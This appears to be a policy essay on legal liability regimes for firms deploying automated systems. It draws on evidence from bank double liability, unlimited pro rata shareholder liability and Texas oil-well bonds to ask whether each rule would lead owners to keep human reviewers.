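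Sources also disagree about what one of the studies found. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, concludes that double liability reduced risk-taking. Aldunate and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues both cite him as finding that banks had more capital under the rule. But Bodenhorn describes a comparison in the same article in which capital ratios fell in Mississippi, which adopted double liability in 1914, relative to Alabama, which did not. The two accounts may refer to different tests. Mississippi also introduced deposit insurance and rewrote its banking regulations that year, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of double liability alone.

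Share prices avoid some of these problems, since investors may know more about a bank than its accounts show. Aldunate and colleagues describe two studies that used share prices, both with small samples. Benjamin Esty (1998), in *The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking*, examined 84 publicly traded state banks in California, Illinois and Missouri in the early twentieth century. Returns on their shares and assets varied more under limited liability, as one would expect if banks with limited liability took more risks. Charles Calomiris and Berry Wilson (2004), in *Bank Capital and Portfolio Management*, examined about 40 traded banks in New York City between 1929 and 1933 and found that asset returns varied less under limited liability.

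### Ordinary years and crises

A rule that makes bankers careful in ordinary years may do little in a general collapse, when careful banks also fail and many shareholders cannot pay their assessments. Grossman concluded that double liability did not guarantee stability during widespread distress. According to Aldunate and colleagues, his state-level data for 1892 to 1930 show that states with single liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises, particularly in 1930.

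Other evidence does not fit this pattern. Tyler Goodspeed studied banks before 1863 and found that those with single liability were more likely to fail in the Panic of 1837, with no significant difference in calmer years. Kris Mitchener, in an earlier study of his own, found no significant relation between liability and bank closures in county data for 1929 to 1933. However, Aldunate and colleagues found a clear advantage for double liability in the same years.

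The studies probably disagree partly because they chose different comparisons. Bank failures in the Depression were concentrated in particular regions. If a farm crisis hits mainly states with double liability, the state totals will make the rule look harmful, even if each bank would have done worse without it. Matching neighbouring areas by the failure rate of their national banks reduces this problem. Grossman's data also end in 1930, before most of the Depression.

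| Study | Banks and period | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aldunate and colleagues | 4,222 state banks in 12 states, 1928–33 | Single and double liability in neighbouring areas | 29% more distress under single liability; similar leverage and cash in 1928 |
| Anderson and colleagues | 302 Federal Reserve members in New York and New Jersey, 1925–32 | State and national banks in each state | No detectable difference in cash or capital before the Depression; single-liability banks then lost 2.75 points more deposits per half-year |
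| Koudijs and colleagues | New England banks, 1867–80 | Presidents who married before and after changes in property law | More risk and larger losses where presidents had less to lose |
| Mitchener and Richardson | State averages, 1910–55 | States and years with and without double liability | About $0.50 less in assets per dollar of capital under double liability |
| Bodenhorn | New York and Rhode Island banks before the Civil War | Before and after adoption | Leverage up by about 25 points under double liability |
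| Macey and Miller | American banks | Banks with and without double liability | Less capital under double liability |
| Grossman | State-level data, 1892–1930 | States with and without double liability | Less risk-taking under double liability, but no guarantee of stability in crises |
| Esty | 84 traded banks in three states, early 1900s | Stricter and looser liability | Returns varied more under limited liability |
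| Calomiris and Wilson | About 40 traded New York City banks, 1929–33 | Stricter and looser liability | Asset returns varied less under limited liability |
| Goodspeed | American banks before 1863 | Single and double liability | More failures under single liability in the Panic of 1837 |
| Mitchener | County data, 1929–33 | Single and double liability | No significant relation with closures |

The comparison by Aldunate and colleagues deserves the most weight on whether double liability prevented bank failures. They observed failures directly, for thousands of individual banks, and chose their comparison areas carefully. The main weakness is that liability laws in these 12 states had not changed since 1893, so the researchers could not compare the same banks before and after a change, and the states may differ in unmeasured ways. The New England study is less vulnerable to that problem and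 points in the same direction. The two studies are not fully independent, because Peter Koudijs co-wrote both.

Even if double liability caused the whole gap, its benefit was limited, since nearly three in ten banks subject to it still got into trouble during the Depression.

### Owner-managers and scattered shareholders

Double liability applied to all shareholders, including those with no say in the bank's lending. Aldunate and colleagues suspect that most of the effect they found came from managers and directors. Managers in the 1920s usually owned large amounts of their bank's stock, and the law encouraged this. According to Anderson and colleagues, every director of a national bank had to own shares with a par value of at least $1,000, most states had similar rules, and the top managers sat on the board.

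Managers could also close a bank while it was still able to pay everyone, which would spare shareholders an assessment. Mitchener and Richardson, drawing on Macey and Miller, report that 22.8% of the national banks founded between 1863 and 1912 closed voluntarily, while a little under 5% failed and never recovered. This is consistent with owners wanting to close early, but it is not strong evidence that double liability was the reason, because there is no comparable figure for similar banks without it.

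The New England results give more support to the suspicion about managers, since the person whose wealth was at risk also ran the bank. There is much less evidence about scattered shareholders. Aldunate and colleagues compared states with different rules, but did not test whether the rule worked better at banks with a few large owners. Half the banks in their sample had assets of less than about $530,000, and many were probably local businesses whose owners knew the management well.

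In theory, double liability might even have attracted the wrong shareholders. People with little money had less to lose from an assessment, so they might have bought the shares that wealthier investors avoided, and they would have had little reason to restrain the managers. Martin Van Buren worried about this as governor of New York, but Aldunate and colleagues say that historical research has not supported his concern.

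The closest tests of double liability in widely held companies are two studies of traded banks, one by Esty and one by Calomiris and Wilson, and they disagree. A small shareholder could vote at the annual meeting, complain or sell. It remains unknown whether the prospect of an assessment led many small shareholders to do any of these things in time to change how a bank was run.

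## Extending shareholder liability to firms that automate

Congress designed double liability for people who had chosen to deal with a bank, but many of the people an automated system could harm have no dealings by choice with the firm that runs it. In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman proposed a rule for such victims, with oil spills and toxic chemicals in mind rather than software. If a company could not pay the damages it owed for a tort, its shareholders would pay the rest in proportion to their shares, with no upper limit.

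### Unlimited liability in proportion to shares

This is California's former pro rata rule, restricted to torts. Lenders and suppliers could still claim only against the company's own assets, because they can examine those assets before agreeing to a contract.

In *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) imagine a chemical company whose subsidiary leaks toxic gas. Courts award the victims $10bn, but the subsidiary has only $20m and its parent has $5bn. Limited liability could leave the victims with only the subsidiary's $20m. Under unlimited liability, the parent would pay its whole $5bn and its shareholders would pay nearly $5bn more. Someone with $50,000 of the parent's stock would lose that and owe almost another $50,000.

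Hansmann and Kraakman expect the rule to apply mostly to parent companies and owners of companies with few shareholders. But they would apply it to listed companies too, because any exception would encourage evasion. If the law made only sole owners liable, a parent could escape liability by selling 5% of its subsidiary to the public. Listed companies can also cause more harm than they can pay for. By 1991 asbestos claims had bankrupted eleven large companies. The trust that took over most of the value of one of them, Johns-Manville, exhausted its $1.7bn after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims.

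Shares in a listed company change hands constantly, so the law must specify which shareholders owe the money. Suppose an automated system misreads medical scans for three years before anyone notices. If liability fell on whoever held shares when each error happened, a court would have to divide the bill among everyone who had owned the stock in those three years. If it fell on whoever held shares at the final judgment, shareholders would have years in which to sell to people with no money. Hansmann and Kraakman would instead place liability on whoever holds shares when victims file their claims, or when management learns that claims are very likely, if that happens first. Later buyers would owe nothing for those claims, so trading could continue.

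They also answer most of Easterbrook and Fischel's objections about share markets. Rich and poor shareholders would owe the same amount per share, so a share would be worth about the same to both, and investors could still spread their risk over many companies. Hansmann and Kraakman guess that even a catastrophic judgment would seldom be more than five times a listed company's value. With a judgment that large, an investor who had put $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio into the company would lose $25,000, which is painful but no worse than a bad year in the market.

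That guess is less reassuring for shareholders in a small deployer, because if a firm worth $100m caused $10bn of harm, the same $5,000 investment could cost its owner about $500,000.

### Shareholders whom courts cannot reach

Two law professors, Joseph Grundfest and Janet Cooper Alexander, replied in 1992 that the rule would be very hard to enforce. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability*, describe Grundfest's argument that people whom American courts could not make pay would buy the shares of dangerous companies, because those shares would be worth more to them than to anyone else. Other investors would hold safer shares and use other securities to restore roughly their previous mix of risk and return. As a result, few of the shareholders who owed money under the rule would ever pay it.

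Companies could speed this up by raising most of their money from convertible bonds and similar securities, which behave like shares without legally being shares. Or a bank could create a fund whose only asset was one dangerous company's stock. The fund would be the shareholder, and its investors would hold only bonds and options. Hansmann and Kraakman think judges would treat these investors as shareholders, just as judges had done with the owners of holding companies that held bank shares.

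Small shareholders might each owe less than it would cost to sue them. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that a federal law could bring all the claims before one court and charge the cost of collection to shareholders who refused to pay. Ownership through funds makes collection easier because there are fewer shareholders to pursue and they have more money. Institutions already held about 45% of American shares in 1990. A mutual fund would pay its part from its own assets, and its investors would owe something only if those assets ran out.

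Hansmann and Kraakman concede that foreign shareholders are the hardest case, because no American law can make a foreign court collect the money. They suggest that in dangerous industries at least 60% of shareholders should be American residents, institutions with substantial assets in the United States, or investors from countries that agree by treaty to let American courts judge such claims. They admit that they chose 60% arbitrarily, and suggest that companies with very large liability insurance could be exempt.

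Alexander objects that a single state cannot impose the rule on shareholders who live elsewhere, and that the Constitution might forbid it from trying. Hansmann and Kraakman cite Supreme Court decisions of 1901 and 1914 that let California hold out-of-state shareholders liable, even when their companies were incorporated in other states. Both sides agree that a federal law would be better.

Receivers collected about half of what bank shareholders owed, but they might collect a larger share after an accident at a single firm that automates. Many bank shareholders had to pay in the middle of a depression, whereas most shareholders of one firm would still be solvent. Fewer would be solvent if the same system failed at many firms at once.

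### California and American Express

England had almost 1,000 joint-stock companies by 1844, according to Hansmann and Kraakman, and some had thousands of shareholders, any one of whom could in principle have owed all of the company's debts. These companies are evidence against an argument by the law professor Henry Manne, discussed by Easterbrook and Fischel, that a modern company with many small shareholders could not exist without limited liability.

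California is a better test, because its shareholders were still liable when large listed companies had become common. Its rule covered ordinary debts as well as torts. The Supreme Court of California dates the repeal of the constitutional provision to November 1930 and of the matching Civil Code section to August 1931. If investors had feared the liability, share prices should have risen as it ended, but Weinstein (2003) found no evidence that they changed. *Limited Liability in California 1928–31: It's the Lawyers* (Weinstein 2005) argues that lawyers were the ones who wanted the reform.

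American Express was an unincorporated joint-stock company for more than a century after its founding in 1850, so its shareholders had unlimited pro rata liability. Time reported that people had long speculated about what those shareholders would owe if the company failed. Chase National Bank and an affiliate still bought practically all of the stock, though failure seemed unlikely by then. The shares later traded publicly again. Peter Grossman (1995), who is not the Grossman who studied double liability at banks, studied 1950s trading in the shares in *The Market for Shares of Companies with Unlimited Liability*. Weinstein notes that the shares traded actively until the 1960s. American Express adopted limited liability in 1965, and *Don’t Leave Home Without It* reports that the change had little effect on the company's value but made its shares less risky.

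So pro rata liability is compatible with an active share market, and it does not seem to have made capital much more expensive. The same results are less encouraging about deterrence. If ending the liability did not move Californian share prices, investors may have given it little thought while it was in force, and managers may have felt little pressure from it. But the fall in risk at American Express suggests that investors there did take it into account. A small effect would also have been hard to detect in California, which changed its law while the stock market was collapsing. In the survey *Limited Liability*, Carney (1998) judged the evidence on limited liability's effects extremely thin. The California and American Express studies cover prices and trading, so they cannot show whether unlimited liability prevented any accidents.

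### Proposals since the 2008 crisis

The bank rescues of 2008 revived interest in making shareholders pay for bank failures. In *Elective Shareholder Liability* (2012), the law professor Peter Conti-Brown proposed requiring large banks either to fund themselves with much more of their owners' money or to keep less capital and make their shareholders liable, pro rata, for the final cost of any government rescue. The government would collect the money much as it collects a tax, after a delay to avoid billing shareholders in the middle of a crisis.

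Conti-Brown's scheme is closer to the problem of automation than the old double liability was, because taxpayers, like accident victims, never agreed to bear the loss. If deployers had a similar choice, owners who believed their system was safe without reviewers could accept the liability instead of holding more capital. But the choice would also appeal to owners who expected never to pay, so the law would have to require proof that shareholders could meet the liability before a firm could choose it.

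Other proposals would hold decision-makers liable for losses. Hill and Painter, in *Berle's Vision Beyond Shareholder Interests*, argue that investment bankers should have some personal liability.

*Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki, 2026) proposes a federal law that would make whoever controls a business liable for its torts, whether or not they own shares. Victims could usually enforce this in one lawsuit, instead of the thousands that pro rata liability might need. To deal with Grundfest's foreign investors, the law would require owners anywhere in the world to accept the authority of American courts, and would bar those who left a judgment unpaid from doing business in the United States. Liability would fall on whoever controlled the business when the wrongful act took place, even if the harm occurred later. If a court counted dismissing the reviewers as the wrongful act, an owner who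 dismissed them and sold the firm a year before the disaster would still be liable.

These proposals concern either banks or companies in general. LoPucki's law would apply to a business that deploys AI as it would to any other. The ARCH model bill, which is specifically about AI, excludes passive investors.

### Victims who were not watching

Anderson and colleagues saw a danger that depositors would monitor a bank less closely once its shareholders were liable for its losses. This should matter much less for automation, where the victim may be a pedestrian hit by a driverless lorry. Pedestrians don't monitor haulage companies, so there is no monitoring for shareholder liability to weaken.

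Some customers do monitor firms that automate. A hospital that buys an automated service, for example, can ask how the supplier supervises it, but might ask fewer questions if it could recover losses from the supplier's shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman would keep ordinary limited liability for claims by customers who could judge the risk in advance, so these customers would still have a reason to ask.

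Lenders could be a bigger problem. Unsecured lenders now share a bankrupt company's assets with accident victims, so they have some reason to worry about accidents. Hansmann and Kraakman propose paying all lenders before victims, arguing that victims could collect from shareholders, who are usually better placed to watch for accidents. If victims then struggled to collect from shareholders, the change would have left them with less of the company's assets and made lenders less watchful.

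### What each rule would do to the decision about reviewers

Double liability was based on the par value of shares because par value was close to what shareholders had paid in. But Hansmann and Kraakman note that most companies now set par value at zero. At those companies, double liability based on par value would add nothing to what owners can lose.

A modern version could use paid-in capital instead, but a successful software firm may have grown from very little of it. Market value is closer to what the owners have at stake, although the law would have to specify when to measure it. The shares may be worth nothing the day after a disaster. An average over the previous year would be better, but the price could still fall during that year as investors learned of the danger, which would reduce the liability.

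The deployer from the earlier example is worth $100m, of which its owners paid in $40m. A failure would cost outsiders $1bn. Dropping the reviewers saves $3m a year and raises the annual chance of failure by one percentage point. The table assumes that shareholders pay everything they owe, except where noted.

| Rule | Owners' loss in a failure | Extra expected loss per year without reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
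| Limited liability | $100m | $1m |
| Double liability, par value of zero | $100m | $1m |
| Double liability on paid-in capital | $140m | $1.4m |
| Double liability on market value | $200m | $2m |
| Unlimited pro rata liability, half collected | $550m | $5.5m |
| Unlimited pro rata liability, all collected | $1bn | $10m |

No version of double liability makes keeping the reviewers worthwhile for the owners. Double liability on paid-in capital would change their decision only if the reviewers cost between $1m and $1.4m a year. To break even on keeping the reviewers, the owners would need to have $300m at stake, which would require a charge of five times paid-in capital, or $200m.

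Unlimited liability would work even if collection went fairly badly. After the firm's own $100m went to the victims, shareholders would owe the remaining $900m of the $1bn loss. They would break even if they expected to pay $200m of that, or about 22%. Debt would also no longer protect them, as long as collection was complete. If lenders had provided half of the firm's $100m, they would take back $50m, the victims would get the other $50m, and shareholders would owe $950m. Including the $50m they had invested in the firm and lost, shareholders would still bear the full $1bn.

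The average doesn't show the conflict between shareholders that arises if courts can reach only some of them. Suppose holders of 60% of the shares would pay in full, and holders of the other 40% live where nobody can collect from them. The reviewers cost the liable shareholders $1.8m a year and save them $6m in expected losses. They cost the unreachable shareholders $1.2m and save them only $0.4m. If the unreachable shareholders held most of the votes, they could push for the firm to drop the reviewers, even though the owners as a whole would be worse off. Hansmann and Kraakman's 60% minimum would give the liable shareholders a majority if each share carried one vote.

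### Managers who own few shares

Double liability probably worked best on bankers who owned much of their bank. The managers of a listed company usually decide whether to keep the reviewers, but they often own little of the company. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that liability would still influence managers through the share price, which managers care about. Investors who might have to pay for a disaster would demand more information about the risk and pay less for shares in dangerous companies. They add that if shareholders had no influence over managers, making the company itself pay damages would be equally pointless, because that money also comes from shareholders.

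This is a good argument against giving up on shareholder liability, but share prices can reflect only what investors know. Outsiders may not know whether a firm's reviewers have enough time to check anything. The accounts might show the number of reviewers, but probably not the four hundred approvals an hour.

Making managers personally liable for a disaster would avoid this, since they know how the oversight works. Suppose a chief executive has $20m of personal wealth and receives a bonus of 1% of profits. Dropping the reviewers would increase the bonus by $30,000 a year but add $200,000 a year to the chief executive's expected losses, so the reviewers would stay. However, the same chief executive would also keep reviewers who cost $15m a year to prevent $10m of expected harm, because they would reduce the bonus by only $150,000. Hansmann and Kraakman warn of such excessive caution. They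 also expect some managers to resign, and some firms to pay high salaries to people with little to lose.

### Owners with little else to lose

A company can also avoid unlimited liability by giving the dangerous work to someone who could never pay for a disaster. Hansmann and Kraakman call such owners "high rollers", people with enough money to start the business and not much else. In 1990 a Texas oil trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, charging at least 20 cents a barrel. He planned to sell his U.S. assets and move to Switzerland, out of reach of U.S. courts.

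Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that there are many high rollers, partly because dangerous businesses tend to need expensive, specialised plant. Lenders are reluctant to accept a chemical works as security because it would be hard to sell, so its owner must be rich and has something to lose. Hansmann and Kraakman worry more about tankers, trucks and hotels, which lenders will finance because they are easy to resell. An automated service may need even less capital if it rents its computing power and licenses its software. An insurer or a hospital could dismiss its reviewers and hand their work to a small contractor that had never employed reviewers.

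For oil shipping, Hansmann and Kraakman suggest making the companies that produce or receive the oil liable for spills along with the tanker's owner. The same rule would make the hospital liable for its contractor. They think requiring every tanker to carry substantial insurance might work even better. The amount would only need to be high enough that a company gained nothing by passing its ships to someone with no money.

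## Bonds posted before harm occurs

A bond avoids the trouble of collecting from shareholders after a disaster, because the firm puts up money or someone else's guarantee before it starts work. It forfeits this if it causes harm or fails to meet a duty. (A catastrophe bond, which investors buy and which pays claims after a defined disaster, is a different thing.)

### Cash, letters of credit and sureties

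A bond can take three forms. The firm can deposit cash with the regulator. It can provide a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the regulator on demand. Or it can provide a surety bond, in which a surety, often an insurer, promises to pay if the firm fails to meet its obligations.

The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry, accepts performance bonds, letters of credit and cash deposits. Under its instructions, *Individual & Blanket Performance Bonds, Letters of Credit or Cash Deposits* (2005), cash goes into an account in the state's clean-up fund, and the fund keeps the interest.

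If the regulator calls on the bond while the firm is solvent, the owners bear the loss, because either they lose their cash deposit or a bank or surety pays and then reclaims the money from the firm. If the firm is bankrupt, the owners still lose a cash deposit, but a bank or surety has to claim alongside the other creditors and may recover very little.

A surety's right to be repaid by the firm it backs is worth least after a large accident, because the accident is likely to bankrupt the firm. So a surety has to turn weak firms away, charge them for the risk as an insurer would, or demand collateral. If the firm's owners supply full collateral, the surety bond has nearly the same effect on them as a cash deposit.

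A bond also has to last long enough for the harm to be discovered. In Texas, a well operator's surety bond must run for 150 days after the operator's annual registration expires, and a letter of credit must run for 90. That might be enough time to discover an abandoned well, but it would be far too short for a system that misread medical scans for three years before anyone noticed.

### Requiring assets or requiring insurance

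A cash bond is one kind of minimum asset requirement, a rule that only those with enough money may undertake an activity. Shavell's 2005 paper compares such requirements with compulsory insurance. In his model people's assets are fixed, so an asset requirement reduces harm only by keeping out those with the least to lose, who would take the least care. It also keeps out some people whose activity would be worth more than the harm it caused, so the best asset requirement in the model is always lower than the full harm.

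Compulsory insurance lets poorer people take part if they can afford the premium. Someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1m of harm expects to lose only $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so he pays for more of the harm he risks causing. If the insurer can also observe his precautions, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected losses if uninsured. In the model, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care.

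When insurers cannot observe care, an asset requirement may work better than compulsory insurance. One of Shavell's examples, restated for firms and in millions of dollars, shows why. An accident costs $100m, and precautions costing $2.49m reduce its probability from 15% to 10%. A firm with $50m in assets takes the precautions because they reduce its expected loss by $2.5m, but a firm with $20m does not, because they would reduce its expected loss by only $1m.

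An asset requirement of $50m keeps out the careless firm without affecting the careful one. An insurance requirement could also keep out the careless firm, but the law would have to require about $87m of cover and assets combined, since the business may be worth up to $13m to that firm. The careful firm would then have to buy some insurance too. After paying the premium, it would have only about $46m left to lose, and it would stop taking precautions because they would save it slightly less than they cost.

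Insurance may do better than an asset requirement, even when the insurer can't observe what the firm does, if precautions make little difference and what matters is whether the activity is worth doing at all. A firm with a valuable business but little money can often pay a premium when it could not meet an asset requirement.

Shavell adds that a firm can borrow against its future profits to pay an insurance premium, so compulsory insurance for the full harm is a good rule if insurers can observe how careful the firm is. He also points out that a firm's assets are not fixed, because owners can put in more money. In a 1995 model by Rohan Pitchford, which Shavell discusses, asset requirements make owners invest more in a firm, and the firm becomes more careful because it has more to lose. A bond could make a firm keep its reviewers for the same reason.

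Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, change one of Shavell's assumptions by modeling care as reducing the size of an accident but not its probability. This fits much of human oversight. A reviewer who notices that a system is wrongly rejecting insurance claims cannot prevent the first mistake, but may stop the system after fifty rejections instead of fifty thousand.

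A firm that an accident will bankrupt anyway gains nothing by making the harm somewhat smaller, so care becomes all or nothing. Suppose a failure has a 1% chance of happening each year whatever the firm does. It costs $100m if the firm spends $1m a year on oversight and $1bn if it does not. A firm with $150m could pay for the smaller failure in full. But oversight would bring its expected yearly cost to $2m ($1m plus 1% of $100m), against $1.5m without oversight (1% of $150m), so it takes no care. Oversight starts to pay only when the firm has $200m. In general, the threshold is

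harm with proper care + cost of care / probability of an accident.

If careless firms are dangerous enough, the best rule bars every firm below the threshold, including some that could pay for the accidents they would cause if they were careful. By contrast, the best rule in Shavell's model always admits some firms that could not pay in full.

Kim and Koh also find that a requirement firms can meet with insurance should be set at least as high as one they must meet with assets alone, and that the result is at least as good for society. However, they assume that insurance does not weaken the incentive to take care, so their result does not apply to the case in which Shavell found that asset requirements could be better.

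Both models assume that the regulator knows roughly how much harm is possible. In 1990 the ecological economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed "assurance bonds" for activities whose dangers are still uncertain. A firm would deposit an amount equal to the current best estimate of the largest damage it might do. It would get the money back, with part of the interest, as it showed that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than estimated. The firm would have to prove that its activity was safe, and would profit from research that lowered the estimate. A deployer could recover part of its deposit by showing that its reviewers limited the largest possible damage. But a firm worth $100m that might cause $1bn of harm would have to deposit $1bn before it could start.

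### Oil and gas in Texas

The best evidence on how bonds work in practice comes from a Texas law of June 2001, which extended to all well operators a bond requirement that had previously applied to only some. When a well stops producing, its operator has to plug it so that it does not leak methane or contaminate groundwater. If the operator has gone out of business, the well becomes an orphan and the state usually pays to plug it. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the law to study how the ability to escape liability through bankruptcy affects an industry.

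The bonds were small, but so were many operators. The Texas Natural Resources Code (2026), under *Blanket Bond*, requires $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. An operator could instead post $2 per foot of its wells' combined depth. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* covers 8,235 firms that produced oil or gas in the six years before the change. In 2010 dollars, firms in the smallest fifth each earned less than about $27,000 a year, while those in the largest fifth each earned more than about $1m.

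The bond requirement took effect in March 2002 and applied to each firm from its next annual licence renewal. The regulator assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose a late one, and firms with different months were similar in size. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that had posted bonds with the output of similar firms that did not have to yet, over the year after the requirement took effect.

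Many small firms left the industry instead of posting a bond.

| Share of firms leaving (years run from March to February) | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

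Boomhower estimates that the bond requirement raised the exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points across all firms. When he compared Texas with Louisiana to check for a national shock, the estimate rose slightly to 7.5 points. Output fell by about 5% at the smallest 80% of firms once they had to post a bond. Renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output in other years.

Many of the small firms' wells passed to other operators. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases (the right to produce from a particular piece of land) changed hands in the year the requirement took effect, compared with 9.0% in the years around it. For their better leases, the shares were 12.8% and 3.9%. Transfers were most common in a firm's renewal month and the two months before it.

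Firms that left after the bonds were in place abandoned far fewer wells. Among the smallest 80%, the number of orphaned wells per lease fell from about 0.09 to 0.03. In total, departing firms orphaned about 16 wells a month before the change and about three a month afterwards. The largest firms had orphaned few wells before the change, and their rate did not clearly change.

Pollution fell as well. Violations of water-protection rules dropped by about a quarter per lease, and by a third among the smallest 80% of firms. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% with Louisiana as the comparison.

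The pollution results are less certain than those for exit and output. They come mainly from comparing the years before and after the law passed, and the blowout figures are statewide totals that Boomhower could not reliably match to individual firms. He did check the regulator's other rule changes in 2001 and 2002. Most were procedural, such as letting firms apply for permits electronically, and are unlikely to explain the improvement.

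### Who left and who stayed

Boomhower concludes that most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. This is a selection effect, which could have happened even if no driller had become more careful. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price of cover depended on a driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage, and the small drillers with the worst records left the market. The association credits the fall in violations both to these departures and to better practices, without saying how much each contributed. Because so many firms left and so many leases changed hands, selection probably accounts for much of the fall.

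These small bonds had surprisingly large effects. One reason may be that every operator eventually has to plug its wells. If a firm plans to abandon its wells, a $25,000 bond raises the cost of doing so by up to $25,000. A firm with a 1% chance of a disaster would expect to lose only $250 of the same bond. Another may be that a firm had to find a surety willing to back it, which is harder for a firm with a bad record even if the bond is small.

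It also helped in Texas that the larger firms were the cleaner ones. A bond favours firms that have money or can persuade a surety to trust them. If a rich firm has dismissed its reviewers and a poor one has kept them, a cash bond could drive out the safer firm.

### Bonds that cover a fraction of the damage

Plugging an oil or gas well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. A Texas operator with 99 wells posts a bond of about $505 per well. One with 1,000 wells posts $250 per well and can add another thousand without increasing the bond. The oil and gas lawyer John McFarland notes that the state last revised these amounts in 1991. For idle offshore wells, however, Texas required operators to post $100,000 for each well after the first, which was the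 presumed cost of plugging it.

Other bonds are also too low. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that in 11 of 13 states, state bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphaned well. Bonds on federal land averaged about $2,122 per well in 2019, according to a government figure cited by the campaign group Public Citizen. That would pay for about 6% of even a cheap $35,000 clean-up. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) estimates that there were at least 15,913 known orphaned wells on federal and tribal land at the end of 2021. It gives 2023 as the last year of the old federal minimums.

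Researchers have suggested ways to set bonds better. Ho recommends varying them with factors that affect the cost, such as a well's depth, location and distance from groundwater. *Bonding Requirements for Oil and Gas Wells in Pennsylvania* (Weber, 2021) advises the state to update the amounts every two years and to stop accepting one bond for any number of wells. The same advice would apply to automation, because a deployer that posts one bond and then runs its system in a thousand hospitals has much more potential harm to cover than it had in one hospital.

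A firm can also escape the cost of plugging wells by selling them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, finds that American oil and gas wells change hands often, especially those that bring in little revenue. These wells are particularly likely to go to firms with lower revenues. After a sale, wells produce about as much as similar wells, but their owners are less likely to plug them. In Texas in 2002, by contrast, wells moved towards firms that could meet the new requirement. The difference suggests that when a well is sold, its new owner has to be bonded for the risk. Texas keeps the seller responsible until the buyer has posted enough security, but a buyer whose existing bond already covers up to 99 wells may not have to add anything.

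Texas taxpayers still pay when an operator fails before plugging its wells, according to Marketplace's *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells* (2025). Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* finds that the number of such wells is rising. The 2001 law seems to have changed who produced oil and how carefully, without ensuring enough money for cleanup.

### Firms that cannot get a bond

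Bonds can also exclude firms that would have done no harm. In 2003 Texas legislators considered a bill to repeal parts of the 2001 law. According to the Texas House Research Organization, the bill's supporters said that many small producers could not get a bond at a reasonable price. A surety has to investigate each firm before backing it, and for a very small firm this may cost more than the risk. However, Boomhower finds a decline in high-cost production whose social cost may have exceeded its benefit.

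The dispute is larger offshore, where companies must dismantle wells and platforms they have finished using. By June 2023 more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf of Mexico were overdue for removal. A federal rule that took effect in June 2024 required drillers to provide just under $7bn in extra guarantees, by the government's estimate. Insurance Journal reports that the sureties of one independent driller, W&T Offshore, then demanded $250m in additional collateral. W&T sued, claiming that the sureties had colluded and were using the new rule to demand more security for bonds on which it had already paid premiums.

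Opponents said the rule would fall hardest on smaller companies, since large ones could often avoid posting more money through their credit ratings or oil reserves. Exempting a large company may be fair if it can pay for its own clean-up. A surety that demands collateral from W&T is doing roughly what it should, since it would otherwise bear the loss if the company failed. W&T's complaint about collusion is a separate matter. If a few sureties dominate a market, they can charge careful firms too much, and firms that must post a bond by law have little choice but to pay.

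Like Hansmann and Kraakman, Shavell would treat a firm's own customers differently from outsiders. He thinks requiring bonds or insurance for harm to customers tends to do more harm than good.

### What a bond would do to the decision about reviewers

In the earlier example, dropping the reviewers saves the deployer $3m a year and adds one percentage point to the annual chance of failure, so the deployer's owners break even on keeping the reviewers if a failure would cost them $300m. For the surety bonds in the table, the assumption is that the surety recovers nothing from the bankrupt firm and charges only what it expects to pay out.

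| Bond | Owners' loss in a failure | Extra expected cost per year without reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $100m | $1m |
| $5m of new money | $105m | $1.05m |
| $50m set aside from existing equity | $100m | $1m |
| $200m of new money | $300m | $3m |
| $200m surety bond, same price with or without reviewers | $100m | $1m |
| $200m surety bond, price reflects reviewers | $100m | $3m |

A bond of $5m, the amount California has accepted from companies testing self-driving cars, adds only $50,000 a year to the cost of dropping the reviewers. A bond of $200m brings the owners to the break-even point if they put in new money. If the firm instead borrows the $200m and its owners pledge no collateral, the lenders will lose it in a failure and the owners will still lose only $100m. A regulator would have to check where the money came from.

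A bond funded with money the firm already has helps victims, because the owners cannot pay that money out as dividends and other creditors cannot claim it. It usually does not increase what the owners can lose, since they would lose the money in a failure anyway. If they would otherwise have withdrawn the money before a failure, the bond also makes them more careful.

A surety bond can work as well as cash without requiring the owners to put up $200m, but only if the surety can tell whether the firm has reviewers. It would then charge $0.2m a year for a firm with reviewers and $2.2m for one without. The $2m difference plus the owners' own extra risk of $1m equals what they save by dropping the reviewers. If the surety cannot tell, it charges the same premium either way, and the owners drop the reviewers.

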